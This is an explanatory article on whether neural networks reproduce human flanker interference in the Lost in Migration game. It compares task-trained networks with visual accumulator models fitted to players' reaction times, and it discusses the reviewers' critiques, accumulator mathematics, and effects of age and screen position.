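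All 75 networks also started from the same initial weights, so they differ only because they trained on different samples of images from one game. A result that holds across all of them is unlikely to depend on the sample. But it is weaker evidence about networks with other initial weights than the results of the digit study by Rafiei and colleagues, in which each of the 60 networks started from its own random weights.

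### Equal accuracy, unequal confidence

The task-optimized networks showed no congruency effect in accuracy on the test images. Jaffe and colleagues conclude that training a network to do a task is not enough to reproduce a behaviour that people show in nearly every task of this kind. They see this as a challenge to the common, often unstated assumption that a network that learns to do a task well will represent the images much as people do.

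A network that rarely makes mistakes can show only a small accuracy effect, so high accuracy may partly explain why networks differ from people. It can't be the full explanation, because the players were also highly accurate and still made more errors on incongruent trials.

By contrast, the network's average confidence was higher on congruent images than on incongruent ones (Wilcoxon signed-rank W = 21, Cohen's d = 0.99). Jaffe and colleagues measured confidence as the probability the network assigned to the direction it chose.

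The Wilcoxon test ranks the 75 differences from smallest to largest, ignoring their direction, and W is the sum of the ranks of the differences that go against the trend. The ranks from 1 to 75 add up to 2,850, so a W of 21 is very low, and the effect is very consistent across networks. Since 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21, at most six networks can have been more confident on incongruent images, and any that were had one of the 21 smallest differences.

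The size of the fall in confidence remains unclear. Cohen's d of 0.99 means that the average fall was about as large as one standard deviation. A fall from 0.95 to 0.75 could give that value, and so could a fall from 0.999 to 0.995 if the networks were very similar. Networks that share their initial weights and train on images from the same game may well be similar.

### The dispute over the missing reaction times

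*eLife* published the study along with its reviewers' comments. One reviewer saw no reason for the networks to lack RTs. The networks were already trained, and the researchers had an evidence accumulation model, so they could have attached it to the networks' outputs and generated RTs to compare with the players'.

Jaffe and colleagues replied that this would greatly expand the study, because there is no agreed way to turn the outputs of a trained network into drift rates. They listed three methods from earlier work. One converts distances between images in the network's last layer into drift rates. Another relates the raw outputs to drift rates by fitting extra constants for each participant. The third uses the softmax probabilities directly, which gives RTs on a different scale from human ones. They added the confidence analysis as a compromise and call confidence a coarse proxy for RT.

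An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a network's raw output for the correct direction is 8 on a congruent image and 6.4 on an incongruent one, and its other three outputs are 0. Softmax turns these into confidences of 0.999 and 0.995. Let the accumulator have a threshold of 100 units and a non-decision time of 250 ms, and ignore random variation:

| Source of the drift rate | Congruent RT | Incongruent RT | Congruency effect |
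|---|---|---|---|
| Half the softmax probability | 450 ms | 451 ms | 1 ms |
| One sixteenth of the raw output | 450 ms | 500 ms | 50 ms |

The same network shows almost no congruency effect under the first rule and one typical of humans under the second. Softmax squeezes all high values towards 1, so a large difference between raw outputs can almost disappear.

An accumulator would also add random variation, which could change the accuracy result. A network without noise answers correctly whenever the correct output is even slightly higher than the others. If drift rates vary from trial to trial, that variation can overturn a narrow lead more easily than a wide one. The combined model would therefore make more errors on incongruent images if the correct direction has a narrower lead on them, even though the network alone does not. The equal accuracy that Jaffe and colleagues found describes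 networks without noise, while the players' errors come from a noisy system.

The reviewer's test would have been worth running, even though the reply is right that a single choice of mapping would have settled little. A researcher could fit the accumulator's constants to a player's congruent trials only, then predict the incongruent ones. The constants then couldn't be adjusted to match the size of the congruency effect. In the example, a player with an effect of 45 ms would be strong evidence against the first rule. A failed prediction would be harder to interpret, since either the network or the mapping could be wrong, but a rule that worked for most of the 75 players would be good evidence that task training produces human-like slowing.

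Without such a test, nobody knows how many milliseconds interference would add to the networks' response times, whether it would be larger in slow responses than in fast ones, or whether a network would be slow on the same images as the player whose trials it learned from. The materials for the test have been public since February 2025. *Data and models for "An image-computable model of speeded decision-making"* (Jaffe, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) contains the weights of all 75 task-optimized networks, their answers, and the players' trial records. No published study appears to have added an accumulator to these networks.

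### When flankers are worth using

The flankers in Lost in Migration are not quite irrelevant, because they carry information about the target. This weakens one explanation for the equal accuracy, that a network rewarded for correct answers learns to ignore irrelevant flankers. It also weakens the same reviewer's remark that an optimal model would focus on only a tiny part of the image.

Half the trials are congruent, so when the flankers point left, the target also points left with probability 1/2. If the incongruent trials are spread evenly over the other three directions, the target points up, right or down with probability 1/6 each. Left is then three times as likely as any other direction before the player sees the target.

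In 2009, Angela Yu, Peter Dayan and Jonathan Cohen used this kind of reasoning to give a rational account of interference. On their account, flankers affect people because people make sensible inferences from evidence that is still poor, so the effect should depend on how clearly the person sees the target.

To illustrate, suppose the flankers point left and the target points up. A weak first glance at the target makes "up" twice as well supported as any other direction, and a clear image makes it 1,000 times as well supported. Multiplying the starting odds by this evidence gives the following:

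| Direction | Odds before seeing the target | Odds after a weak glance | Odds with a clear image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left (flankers) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Up (target) | 1 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Down | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After the weak glance, the wrong answer is still ahead by 3 to 2, so the best guess is wrong. If a second glance of the same quality doubles the support for "up" again, the correct answer leads by 4 to 3. Someone who sometimes responds after one glance will therefore make fast errors on incongruent trials. With the clear image, the correct answer is well ahead after one glance.

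The clear image also reproduces what Jaffe and colleagues found. On the incongruent trial, the probability of "up" is 1,000 out of 1,005, or 0.995. On a congruent trial with an equally clear target, the flankers and the target both support "left", making it 3,000 times as likely as each of the other directions, with a probability of 0.999. An ideal observer with a clear view would make almost no errors on either kind of trial but would be slightly more confident on congruent ones.

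This does not prove that the networks learned the statistics of the game. Congruent images may be easier because a network that picks up the wrong bird still gets the right answer. Changing the proportion of congruent trials would help to separate the two explanations. If only a quarter of the training trials were congruent, the flankers' direction would not help to predict which of the four possible directions the target faced, so any remaining difference in confidence would need another cause.

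The task-optimized networks had no equivalent of the weak glance. They received the whole image at once, without noise, and training didn't penalize them for taking time. Apart from small shifts and distortions of the training images, nothing made the central bird's direction uncertain.

### Interference as the best policy

Shvartsman, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Normative Theory of Decision Making From Multiple Stimuli*, extend the rational account to continuous time. Their contextual diffusion model accumulates evidence about the target and the flankers separately and then combines the two. For a task with left and right arrows, let z_T be the evidence that the target points right and z_F the evidence that the flankers point right. Negative values favour left. The total evidence for responding "right" is

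Z = z_T + log[(P(RR)e^(z_F) + P(LR)) / (P(RL)e^(z_F) + P(LL))],

where the first letter in each pair gives the direction of the flankers and the second that of the target. P(LR), for example, is how often the person expects left flankers around a right target.

If three quarters of the trials are congruent, P(RR) and P(LL) are each 0.375, and P(RL) and P(LR) are each 0.125. Flankers that clearly point left then shift the total towards "left" by log 3, the same 3-to-1 advantage as in Lost in Migration. This shift soon levels off, while the evidence about the target continues to grow, so on an incongruent trial the total tends to move towards the wrong response at first and then turn back.

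But in the usual two-arrow task half the trials are congruent, so all four probabilities are 0.25. The fraction is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the flankers have no influence. People still show a clear congruency effect in that task, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, so the statistics of the experiment cannot explain the effect.

Shvartsman and colleagues consider three explanations of flanker interference from earlier work. People may expect the arrows to point the same way more often than they do, perhaps because neighbouring things outside the laboratory usually go together. Their vision may mix evidence from neighbouring positions, so some of the evidence they attribute to the target comes from the flankers. Or their attention may start wide and narrow to the target during the trial.

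The model can produce each of these as the best policy under suitable limits. To model attention, Shvartsman and colleagues let a simulated observer sample the target, the flankers or both, with a penalty of 1 for sampling either alone, 1.5 for sampling both together and 40 for an error. The best policy was to sample both at first and then only the target, much like a narrowing spotlight. Mixing speeds up the build-up of evidence on congruent trials, but the best policy then also requires more evidence on those trials, so the usual congruency effect appears only if the faster build-up outweighs the extra evidence required.

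These simulations use settings chosen to give plausible behaviour, and the model starts from evidence about the arrows instead of an image. They show that interference can be a reasonable result of limited evidence, but they don't establish which limit applies to people. *Joint modeling of choices and reaction times*, a 2024 study with a related approach, treats the flankers as cues to the context and also leaves out the perceptual process.

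Pressure to respond quickly may also be enough to create interference. In *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2025) modelled the Stroop task with two connected maps of simulated neurons, one for meanings and one for words. The model named 84.2% of the colours correctly, and was faster and more accurate when the word matched the colour. Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute the interference to optimizing response times, which makes it a drawback of being efficient overall. Training with cross-entropy on the correct direction puts no pressure on a network to respond quickly.

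### Networks that learn to use a cue

Research on spatial cueing gives the best evidence that networks trained only on a task can show human-like effects of extra information. In the cueing task that Michael Posner developed in the late 1970s, a cue indicates where a target will probably appear. People detect the target faster and more accurately when the cue is right (a valid cue) than when it is wrong. Psychologists usually explain this by covert attention, or attending to a place without moving the eyes.

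In *Emergent human-like covert attention in feedforward convolutional neural networks*, Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein (2024) trained networks to detect targets in noisy images. The networks had no built-in attention mechanism and no limit on resources, yet they detected targets better at the cued location. They also showed two other standard effects. Their performance fell as the number of items in a display rose, and it improved when the surroundings predicted the target's location. Srivastava's thesis, *The Emergence of Human-like Covert Visual Attention in Convolutional Neural Networks*, compares the networks with 18 people on the three tasks.

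The cueing effects were about as large as those of an ideal observer, which makes the best possible use of the image. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that these signs of attention may emerge simply from optimizing accuracy. Chapman and Denison (2025), commenting on a later study of the same networks, also stress that nobody had built attention into them. That study, *Emergent neuronal mechanisms mediating covert attention in convolutional neural networks* (Srivastava, Wang and Eckstein, 2025), examined 1.8 million units across ten networks to find out how the effect arises. The results led the researchers to reanalyse recordings from mice, where they found several types of cell that the networks had predicted and earlier reports had missed.

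*A Task-Optimized Vision–Language Neural Network Produces Human-Like Linguistic Cueing* (Skaza, Shehabi and Eckstein, 2026) tested verbal cues. People heard instructions such as "attend left", which were correct 80% of the time. The target line was tilted by 15° on average and the distractor line by 7°, each with a standard deviation of 3.5°. The researchers trained a network on the same task, combining a convolutional network for the display with a language network for the cue. Valid cues raised the proportion of targets detected by 0.102 in people and 0.098 in the network. In both, direct instructions had more effect than ones like "ignore 3 o'clock".

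These effects are in accuracy, where the networks trained on Lost in Migration showed none. The main difference is probably how ambiguous the images are. In the task of Skaza and colleagues, the tilts of the target and the distractor have overlapping ranges. If the tilts follow independent bell curves, the distractor is tilted more than the target on about 5% of the trials that have a target. On those trials, the display alone suggests the wrong location, so a cue that is right four times out of five is worth using. The flankers in Lost in Migration are also informative, but a network that sees the central bird clearly gains almost nothing from them.

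Noise can also produce human-like reaction times, at least in a much simpler system. In *Computational models of the Posner simple and choice reaction time tasks*, Feher da Silva and Baldo (2015) optimized a Bayesian detector and small networks of simulated spiking neurons to perform a cueing task. The models responded fastest after valid cues and slowest after invalid ones, and they made errors because of noise and misleading cues.

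Jaffe and colleagues therefore showed that training on clear images, with no penalty for time, does not produce the human accuracy effect, but their result is weaker evidence against task training in general. Under the rational account, the effect should appear if the same networks learned the game from images noisy enough to leave the target's direction in doubt. An experimenter could add noise until a network's overall accuracy matched its player's, as Rafiei and colleagues did with digits, and then compare the network's accuracy on congruent and incongruent trials.

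The standard arrow task would be a stricter test. It has two directions and half its trials are congruent, so relying on the flankers would not improve a network's accuracy, even on noisy images. If the network still made more errors on incongruent images, the likely cause would be a failure to separate the target from its neighbours. If it made no more errors on them, the human effect in that task would have to come from something that training on the task leaves out, such as people's prior expectations or the way their attention changes during a trial.

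## Does fitting the network to human responses reproduce the human pattern?

Networks fitted to human responses largely reproduce the human averages. Jaffe and colleagues trained a second set of 75 networks on the players' behavior instead of the correct answers. These networks were slower and less accurate on incongruent trials, and the size of the effect varied among networks much as it did among players. But the training data already contained those averages, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears. The match is also worse for the detailed timing of responses and errors.

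Each of these networks is part of a visual accumulator model (VAM), which fits the network and the accumulator to human responses at the same time. Earlier researchers, including Holmes, Trueblood and their coworkers, combined the two by training the network on its own first and then fitting the accumulator to human responses.

### From the image to the key press

The network has the same seven-layer design as the task-optimized ones. Each convolutional unit takes its input from a 3-by-3 patch of positions. After every convolutional layer, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 block, so the grid shrinks from 128 positions across to 2 over successive layers. In preliminary experiments, networks with three to five layers generally failed to reach human accuracy, and larger ones reached it but took longer to train.

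The two kinds of network differ only in their output. The VAM uses its four outputs as the mean drift rates for "left", "right", "up" and "down", without passing them through softmax, which would compress high values.

The drift rates feed a linear ballistic accumulator (LBA), which Brown and Heathcote (2008) proposed in *The simplest complete model of choice response time*. Each possible response has its own counter, which rises at a constant rate, and the first counter to reach the threshold determines the response. The counters do not affect each other, and nothing random happens once a trial has begun, unlike in the diffusion model, where the tally varies randomly during the trial. Brown and Heathcote found that this simpler model could still account for data from five published experiments, including the shape of the RT distributions and the tradeoff between speed and accuracy. Jaffe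 and colleagues chose it because it can handle more than two responses.

All the randomness comes from two draws made separately for each counter on each trial. The starting level comes from a range between 0 and a maximum, A, with every value equally likely. The drift rate comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the mean that the network supplied. The reaction time is then

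RT = t₀ + (b − k) / d,

where t₀ is the non-decision time, b is the threshold, and k and d are the starting level and drift rate of the winning counter.

For example, suppose the threshold is 1.0, the target's counter starts at 0.2 and the non-decision time is 250 ms. On a congruent trial with a drift rate of 2.5 per second, the counter takes 320 ms to climb the remaining 0.8, so the RT is 570 ms. On an incongruent trial with a drift rate of 2.0 per second, the climb takes 400 ms and the RT is 650 ms, so the incongruent flankers slow the response by 80 ms.

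The units of evidence are arbitrary. Doubling all of the threshold, the starting levels, the mean drift rates and their standard deviation would leave every RT unchanged, so modellers have to fix one of these values. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* also fixes the standard deviation at 1 for this reason.

A player's threshold, starting range and non-decision time are the same for every image, so any congruency effect has to come from the mean drift rates. Williams and colleagues fitted a less restrictive diffusion model, in which the threshold and non-decision time also differed between congruent and incongruent trials. Jaffe and colleagues attribute the RT effect to a lower mean drift rate for the target on incongruent trials, but their model's design allowed few other explanations.

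An error occurs when the counter for a wrong response reaches the threshold first. These counters have negative mean drift rates, so on most trials they never reach it. Occasionally the random draw gives one of them a positive drift rate, and it can then finish first if the target's counter gets a low drift rate. Errors are more common on incongruent trials because the mean drift rate for the flankers' direction is less negative than the means for the wrong responses on congruent trials.

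To see how much difference this makes, suppose the target's drift rate happens to be only 0.5 and all four counters start level. A wrong response then wins if its drift rate is above 0.5:

| Trial | Mean drift rates of the three wrong responses | Chance of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | −2, −2, −2 | 2% |
| Incongruent | −1 (flankers' direction), −2, −2 | 8% |

The means for the wrong responses are all well below zero in both rows, yet raising one of them by one unit roughly quadruples the errors. Most of the extra errors are in the flankers' direction. Jaffe and colleagues found the same pattern in the fitted models, which chose the flankers' direction in the vast majority of their errors on incongruent trials.

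When all four drift rates are negative, no counter reaches the threshold and the model gives no response. This happened on 0.08% of test trials, which the researchers left out. Brown and Heathcote note that a distribution with only positive drift rates would avoid the problem, but they preferred the normal distribution because it makes the mathematics easier.

### Fitting both parts at once

In the VAM's training data, each image comes with the key the player pressed and the response time. Suppose the central bird points up, the flankers point left, and the player wrongly presses "left" after 480 ms. Training a task-optimized network on this image would strengthen "up", whereas training the VAM makes a "left" response at about 480 ms more likely. Because the player answers "up" on most similar trials, the VAM learns drift rates that usually produce "up" and sometimes "left".

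Training the model this way requires the probability that it would produce a given response at a given time. For "left" at 480 ms, the program multiplies the probability density of the "left" counter finishing then by the probability that none of the other three has finished yet. Brown and Heathcote derived an exact formula for this. Because the formula changes smoothly with the drift rates, gradient descent can work backwards from the player's response, through the accumulator, to every weight in the network.

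Jaffe and colleagues treat the network and the accumulator differently. They look for a single best value for each of the network's weights, but for the threshold, starting range and non-decision time they estimate a probability distribution, which also shows how uncertain the values are. The exact distribution is hard to calculate, so they use variational inference. This method picks a simpler distribution, here a three-dimensional bell curve called q, and adjusts it until it is as close as possible to the exact one. Training maximizes a quantity called the evidence lower bound:

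L = E_q[log p(data, θ; w) − log q(θ)].

Here θ stands for the three accumulator settings, w for the network's weights, and E_q for an average over values of θ drawn from q. The first term is high when the settings and weights make the player's responses likely and the settings were plausible before seeing the data. Subtracting the second term stops q from shrinking to a single point. L is called the evidence lower bound because it cannot exceed the logarithm of the total probability of the data, known as the evidence. For fixed network weights, the gap between L and this logarithm measures how far q is from the exact distribution, so raising L brings q closer to it.

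The method builds on *Efficient Selection Between Hierarchical Cognitive Models*, in which Dao, Gunawan and colleagues (2021) used variational inference to fit accumulator models to groups of people. They estimated that it was 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard method, which draws long chains of random samples. Variational inference usually gives accurate averages but tends to understate uncertainty. This should matter little for the VAM, because Jaffe and colleagues use only the averages, and thousands of trials leave little uncertainty about three numbers.

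The researchers split each player's trials into training, validation and test sets as they had for the task-optimized networks, holding out 5,000 trials for testing. Each VAM took about an hour to train on one graphics card and needed 12,800 updates, compared with 1,600 for a task-optimized network. Predicting a player's responses requires learning much more than the direction of a bird, and much of the variation in those responses is unpredictable.

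Ten of the 85 training runs failed, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Three models never did better than chance, and seven got stuck with nearly all their drift rates negative, so they hardly ever responded. Excluding these runs is harmless if the failures were accidents of training, but if some players' data are harder to fit than others', the results describe only players whose data the model can fit.

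### How well the averages match

To test each VAM, Jaffe and colleagues gave it its player's 5,000 held-out images, generated a response and an RT for each, and compared the averages with the player's own. Across the 75 pairs, they found:

| Measure | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | Slope of the best-fitting line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean RT | 0.99 | 0.99 to 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Accuracy | 0.91 | 0.87 to 0.94 | 1.15 |
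| RT congruency effect | 0.77 | 0.67 to 0.86 | 1.01 |
| Accuracy congruency effect | 0.92 | 0.88 to 0.94 | 1.20 |

The correlation measures how closely the 75 points follow a straight line. A slope of 1 would mean that, on average, the models of two players differ by as much as the players do. The slopes for accuracy and its congruency effect are somewhat above 1, but all four slopes are close enough to 1 to show that the models reproduce the approximate size of the differences between players, not just their order.

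The task-optimized networks, which were trained on the correct answers, showed no accuracy effect, but networks with the same architecture, starting weights and images showed a realistic one when trained on the players' responses. The architecture can therefore produce flanker interference, and whether it did depended on which responses it was trained to give.

The VAM also learns which images are difficult without labels marking trials as congruent or incongruent. It receives only pixels, key presses and response times, so it has to find the central bird, detect the conflict and learn how much the conflict slows this player.

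But these correlations are easier to achieve than they look, because the held-out trials contain new images but come from the same person at the same stage of practice as the training trials. Even without a model, using each player's mean RT on the training trials to predict their mean RT on the test trials would probably give a correlation close to 1 across 75 people. The 0.99 shows that the VAM can retain a player's average speed while handling new images, but not that it can predict the speed of someone it has not been trained on.

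By the same standard, the correlation of 0.77 for the RT congruency effect probably reflects a real shortfall in the models. If a player's RTs have a standard deviation of 150 ms, an effect calculated from 2,500 congruent and 2,500 incongruent trials has a standard error of only about 4 ms. The effect usually varies between people by much more than that, so measurement noise is unlikely to explain most of the gap from a perfect correlation. The models account for about 59% of the variance between players in how much the flankers slow them.

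The models also have a rising delta function, like the players. Accumulation models tend to produce one by default, so this is weak support for the models, but it confirms that the fitted drift rates are in a range that produces the human trend.

### Slower with age

The players' mean RTs began to rise at around age 50, and so did those of their models. The models could hardly have missed this, since each one matches its own player's mean RT so closely. The fitted settings are more interesting, because they divide the slowing among several possible causes. Jaffe and colleagues compared six age groups:

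- Non-decision time was longer in the models of older players. This was by far the clearest difference (F = 13.3, p < 0.0000001).
- The target's mean drift rate was lower in older players' models (F = 3.4, p = 0.026 after correction for testing four settings).
- The mean drift rate for the flankers' direction did not change detectably with age.
- Response caution, measured as the distance from the highest possible starting level to the threshold, did not change detectably either.

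Earlier studies had also found longer non-decision times in older people, but those studies had found greater caution as well. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the task, or from the players having had far more practice than participants in a typical study. Practice is a plausible explanation, since someone who has played thousands of rounds of a game that rewards speed has had many chances to stop being overcautious.

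Non-decision time covers both processing the image and moving the finger, so the age result doesn't show that ageing slows movement but not vision. The network takes no time to process an image, so if an older player needs an extra 50 ms to see the birds clearly, the VAM can account for that only through a longer non-decision time or lower drift rates. The age result therefore comes from the accumulator half of the model, and a plain LBA fitted to the same players might have produced much the same thing.

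### The same averages with different distributions

A correlation across people compares one number per player with one number per model, so it can be perfect even if every model has the wrong distribution of RTs. Here is an invented example with five trials per player:

| | RTs (ms) | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Player A | 500, 550, 600, 650, 950 | 650 |
| Model of A | 550, 600, 650, 700, 750 | 650 |
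| Player B | 600, 650, 700, 750, 1,050 | 750 |
| Model of B | 650, 700, 750, 800, 850 | 750 |

The means match exactly, so the correlation and the slope would both be 1. But each player has one very slow response that their model lacks, and the model's other responses are 50 ms too slow, which makes the means equal. A constant error would also leave the correlation and the slope unchanged, for example if every model's congruency effect were 20 ms larger than its player's.

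One of the *eLife* reviewers raised this kind of concern in the published reviews. The reviewer accepts that the VAM fits mean RTs, accuracy and average congruency effects, but judges that it does not match the RT distributions, delta functions or conditional accuracy functions well. The reviewer considers these patterns central to research on conflict tasks and suspects that the LBA is the wrong accumulator for such tasks. The reviewer also suggests that a simpler perceptual task without conflict might have been a better place to start.

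Jaffe and colleagues replied that the models do reproduce the upward trend of the delta function, although its height differs somewhat from the players'. They conceded that the models do not reproduce the conditional accuracy function, because the models do not make the players' fast errors. They also argued that differences between people in the average effect are worth explaining regardless of what happens within a trial.

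An earlier version of the study tried to deal with the problem by fitting five VAMs to each player, one for each fifth of the RT distribution. All three reviewers objected, because choosing the right model to predict a response would require already knowing roughly how fast that response would be. Jaffe and colleagues agreed and removed the analysis.

The study shows example RT distributions for individual players next to those of their models, but its summary statistics are all averages. A fuller test would compare percentiles, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th, of each player's RTs with those of the player's model, separately for congruent and incongruent trials. The models and data are public, so this would require no new training.

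### Would a plain accumulator do as well?

Another reviewer asked Jaffe and colleagues to fit ordinary accumulation models to the same data, to show which results depend on the network. They declined, pointing out that the position and layout of the flock also affect the players' RTs. In an ordinary model, the researcher has to decide in advance how each of these features changes the drift rate, whereas the VAM learns this from the images. Jaffe and colleagues added that they do not claim the VAM fits better than simpler models, and that its advantage is its detailed account of vision.

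The reply's point about the model's purpose is fair, but the four correlations are still hard to interpret. A plain LBA that ignores position and layout needs eight parameters per player: a threshold, a starting range, a non-decision time and five mean drift rates. Two of the drift rates are for congruent trials (one for the target's direction and one for the other directions), and three are for incongruent trials (one for the target's direction, one for the flankers' and one for the rest). This model would probably reproduce mean RT, accuracy and both congruency effects about as well as the VAM, whose network has well over a million weights. If so, the VAM's close match on these averages is no evidence for the network.

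Adding the other features is also more practical than the reply suggests. *Bayesian Inference for Evidence Accumulation Models with Regressors* (2023) presents variational methods for fitting accumulation models whose settings depend on measured features of each trial. It includes a faster version for large data sets. The researcher would still have to choose the features, but could try several sets.

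Dao and colleagues chose among 256 versions of an accumulation model by comparing the probability each gave to responses it was not fitted to. The same method could compare the VAM with a plain LBA that uses the obvious features, since Jaffe and colleagues already have 5,000 held-out trials per player. If the VAM gave those responses a higher probability, the network must have extracted something from the images that the researcher's list of features left out. If the two models tied, the network would add an account of where the drift rates come from, but would not predict behaviour any better.

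### Thousands of trials for each person

The third reviewer was more positive about the study but doubted that most psychologists could use the method. Few laboratories can collect tens of thousands of decisions from one person, so this kind of modelling might remain possible only for companies. Williams and colleagues tested 37 adults on 400 trials each, less than 2% of the number each Lumosity player contributed.

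Jaffe and colleagues suspect that much less data would be enough, though they have not tested this systematically, and they encourage researchers with only a few hundred trials per participant to try the method. They already shift and distort the training images slightly at random to give the network more variety, and they suggest doing this more heavily with small data sets. A researcher could also generate extra RTs from an estimate of the participant's RT distribution.

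Retraining the models on 10,000, 3,000, 1,000 and 300 trials per player from the same dataset could settle the question by showing how quickly the match on the held-out trials declines. The RT congruency effect would probably degrade first, since it is already the weakest of the four.

Sharing information between people might further reduce the number of trials needed from each person. Dao and colleagues use hierarchical models, which assume that each person's settings come from a common distribution, so data from the whole group help to estimate each individual's settings. Jaffe and colleagues fit a separate network to each player, and each network has to learn from scratch how to find the central bird. A single network for everyone, with a few adjustable settings per person, might need far fewer trials from each, although it would be less able to represent differences in how people see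 the display.

### Where the noise comes in

The reviewer who asked for simpler models also questioned the source of the VAM's randomness. The network always gives the same four mean drift rates for the same image, and the model adds trial-to-trial variation afterwards. Researchers who use accumulation models usually assume this variation arises in perception, as it does in RTNet, where the network's weights change from one pass to the next.

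Jaffe and colleagues answered that the VAM does not specify where the variation comes from. The random draw stands for every source of variation, and some of it may come from a sensory process that they have not modelled. The reviewer was not fully satisfied and noted that the study leaves this process unmodelled, although its stated aim is to explain how vision supplies the evidence for decisions.

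The VAM assumes that the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for every image and every response, and that the four draws are independent. Noise in perception would probably behave differently. If a player briefly mistakes an upward bird for a leftward one, the evidence for "up" falls as the evidence for "left" rises. Some images should also be noisier than others, for instance when the flock appears far from where the player is looking. The VAM can give such an image a lower mean drift rate, but it can't make the evidence from it more variable.

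Models with noise in the visual stage, such as RTNet and the spiking model of Johnson and colleagues, avoid these restrictions, but fitting RTNet to each person separately takes too much computation to be practical. Individual fitting is practical with the VAM partly because its noise is fixed, which lets the program calculate the probability of each response with an exact formula instead of simulating the trial many times.

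## Do networks slow down at the same screen positions as people?

Most players of Lost in Migration respond more slowly when the flock appears towards the sides of the window, and the visual accumulator models (VAMs) fitted to them tend to do the same. But the models learned from reaction times that already contained this slowing, so the similarity doesn't show that it has the same cause in both. People see poorly away from the point they are looking at, whereas the network has no gaze and receives every part of the image at the same resolution.

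### Position and layout in the game

Jaffe and colleagues divided the flock's horizontal position into eight bins and its vertical position into six, then compared each player's average RT across the bins. They did the same for the seven layouts of the flock. The table gives the number of players whose averages differed by more than chance would explain, and how well the models matched those players:

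| Feature | Players with a significant effect (of 75) | Averages compared per player | Median correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 72 | 8 | 0.78 |
| Vertical position | 69 | 6 | 0.55 |
| Layout | 60 | 7 | 0.67 |

On average, both players and models were slower in the leftmost and rightmost bins than in any bin between them, and slower in the top and bottom bins than in the two middle ones. The bins stop short of the window's edges, spanning 420 of its 640 pixels horizontally and 150 of its 480 vertically. The vertical line was the fastest layout.

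For each correlation, the researchers paired a player's average RT in each bin with the model's average in the same bin, using the held-out trials. They included only players with a significant position effect. This is sensible because the correlation for a player with a flat curve would mostly reflect noise, but it also means the analysis would miss a model that showed a position effect when the player did not.

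A correlation across only six points is imprecise and has to exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, so the typical match for vertical position would not be convincing for a single player. But a median of 0.55 across 69 players is well above the zero we would expect if the curves were unrelated.

The correlations also don't measure the size of the effect, which may be smaller in the models. For each average curve, Jaffe and colleagues calculated an F-value, which compares the differences between bins with the variation between individuals. For horizontal position, it was 72.6 for the players and 16.8 for the models. For vertical position, it was 113.3 for the players and 17.2 for the models. The models' curves must therefore be flatter than the players', or vary more from one model to the next.

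No player's accuracy depended significantly on position or layout. Jaffe and colleagues warn that the players made so few errors that an effect would have been hard to detect. They ran 225 tests (three features for each of 75 players), and about 11 should have been significant at the 5% level by chance even if there were no effect. Finding none also suggests that the tests were not very sensitive.

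### Why people might be slower near the edges

The players were at home, and nobody recorded where they were looking. The middle of the window is a good place to look while waiting for the next flock, so flocks near the edge probably tend to appear further from where the player is looking. This distance is called *eccentricity* and is usually given in degrees of visual angle. *The effects of eccentricity on attentional capture* found that human RT rises very strongly with the target's eccentricity.

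Part of the reason is that the brain devotes less tissue to each degree of the visual field the further it is from the centre of gaze. Zhang and Fries (2025), in *Eccentricity-dependent saccadic reaction time*, tested this with four macaques that had to look at a dot as soon as it appeared, 2 to 10 degrees from the centre of gaze. In one animal, the typical RT rose by about 5 ms per degree when all the dots were the same size. Enlarging the more distant dots to compensate for the smaller amount of tissue removed the rise in that animal and nearly removed it in two others. But when the dot was already visible and the animal waited for a signal to move its eyes, RT rose with distance whatever the size of the dot. Zhang and Fries suggest that attention takes time to travel outwards from the centre of gaze.

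Players may also move their eyes to the flock before they answer. An eye movement delays the decision but doesn't necessarily weaken the evidence once the birds are in view, so in an accumulation model it belongs in the non-decision time. The VAM has only one non-decision time per player, so it can reproduce a longer delay for flocks near the edge only by lowering their drift rates.

The two explanations imply different congruency effects at the edges of the window. The player in the earlier example had drift rates of 2.5 per second on congruent trials and 2.0 on incongruent ones, with RTs of 570 and 650 ms. If those values apply in the middle of the window and an eye movement adds 30 ms at the edge, the RTs there become 600 and 680 ms, and the congruency effect is still 80 ms. If poorer vision at the edge instead lowers both drift rates by about 0.21, the RTs become 600 and 698 ms, and the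 effect grows to 98 ms. Jaffe and colleagues report the effects of position and congruency separately, but anyone could use the public trial records to check whether the congruency effect grows towards the edges.

### Crowding and response conflict

Crowding is another possible cause. A person who can easily identify a letter in the corner of their eye may fail when other letters are close to it. By Bouma's law, a rule of thumb, flankers crowd a target when they are closer to it than about half its eccentricity, which is its distance from the point of gaze. If the birds in a flock were 50 pixels apart, crowding would begin when the target was about 100 pixels from the player's gaze. The outermost horizontal bins are 150 to 210 pixels from the middle of the range.

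Crowding differs from the response conflict that the flanker task normally measures. Crowding prevents a person from identifying the target, whereas in response conflict they can identify it but the flankers prompt a different response. Researchers usually study crowding in peripheral vision, without time pressure, and measure accuracy. They usually study response conflict near the centre of gaze and measure reaction time.

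Soo, Chakravarthi and Andersen (2017), in *Two Types of Flanker Interference?*, found that crowding and the flanker congruency effect both grew as the flankers came closer. Papadaki, Chakravarthi and Andersen (2026), in *Distinct Spatial Patterns of Flanker Interference Differentiate Visual Crowding From Flanker Compatibility*, asked people to categorise the orientation of a target with flankers in different places. An outer flanker, on the far side of the target from the point of gaze, caused more crowding than an inner one. But an inner flanker caused a larger congruency effect in RT, and this effect was largest when the flanker was far enough away for crowding to be weak.

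Papadaki and colleagues also placed flankers outside the range of crowding and found a larger congruency effect when the flankers lay on the line from the point of gaze through the target than when they lay at right angles to it. Crowding has the same asymmetry. The asymmetry in the congruency effect might explain why the vertical layout was the fastest in Lost in Migration. The flock's position varies much more from side to side than up and down, so the flankers in a vertical layout are usually at right angles to the line from gaze to target, while those in a horizontal layout usually lie along it. If this explanation is right, the vertical layout's advantage should be largest when the flock is at the left or right of the window.

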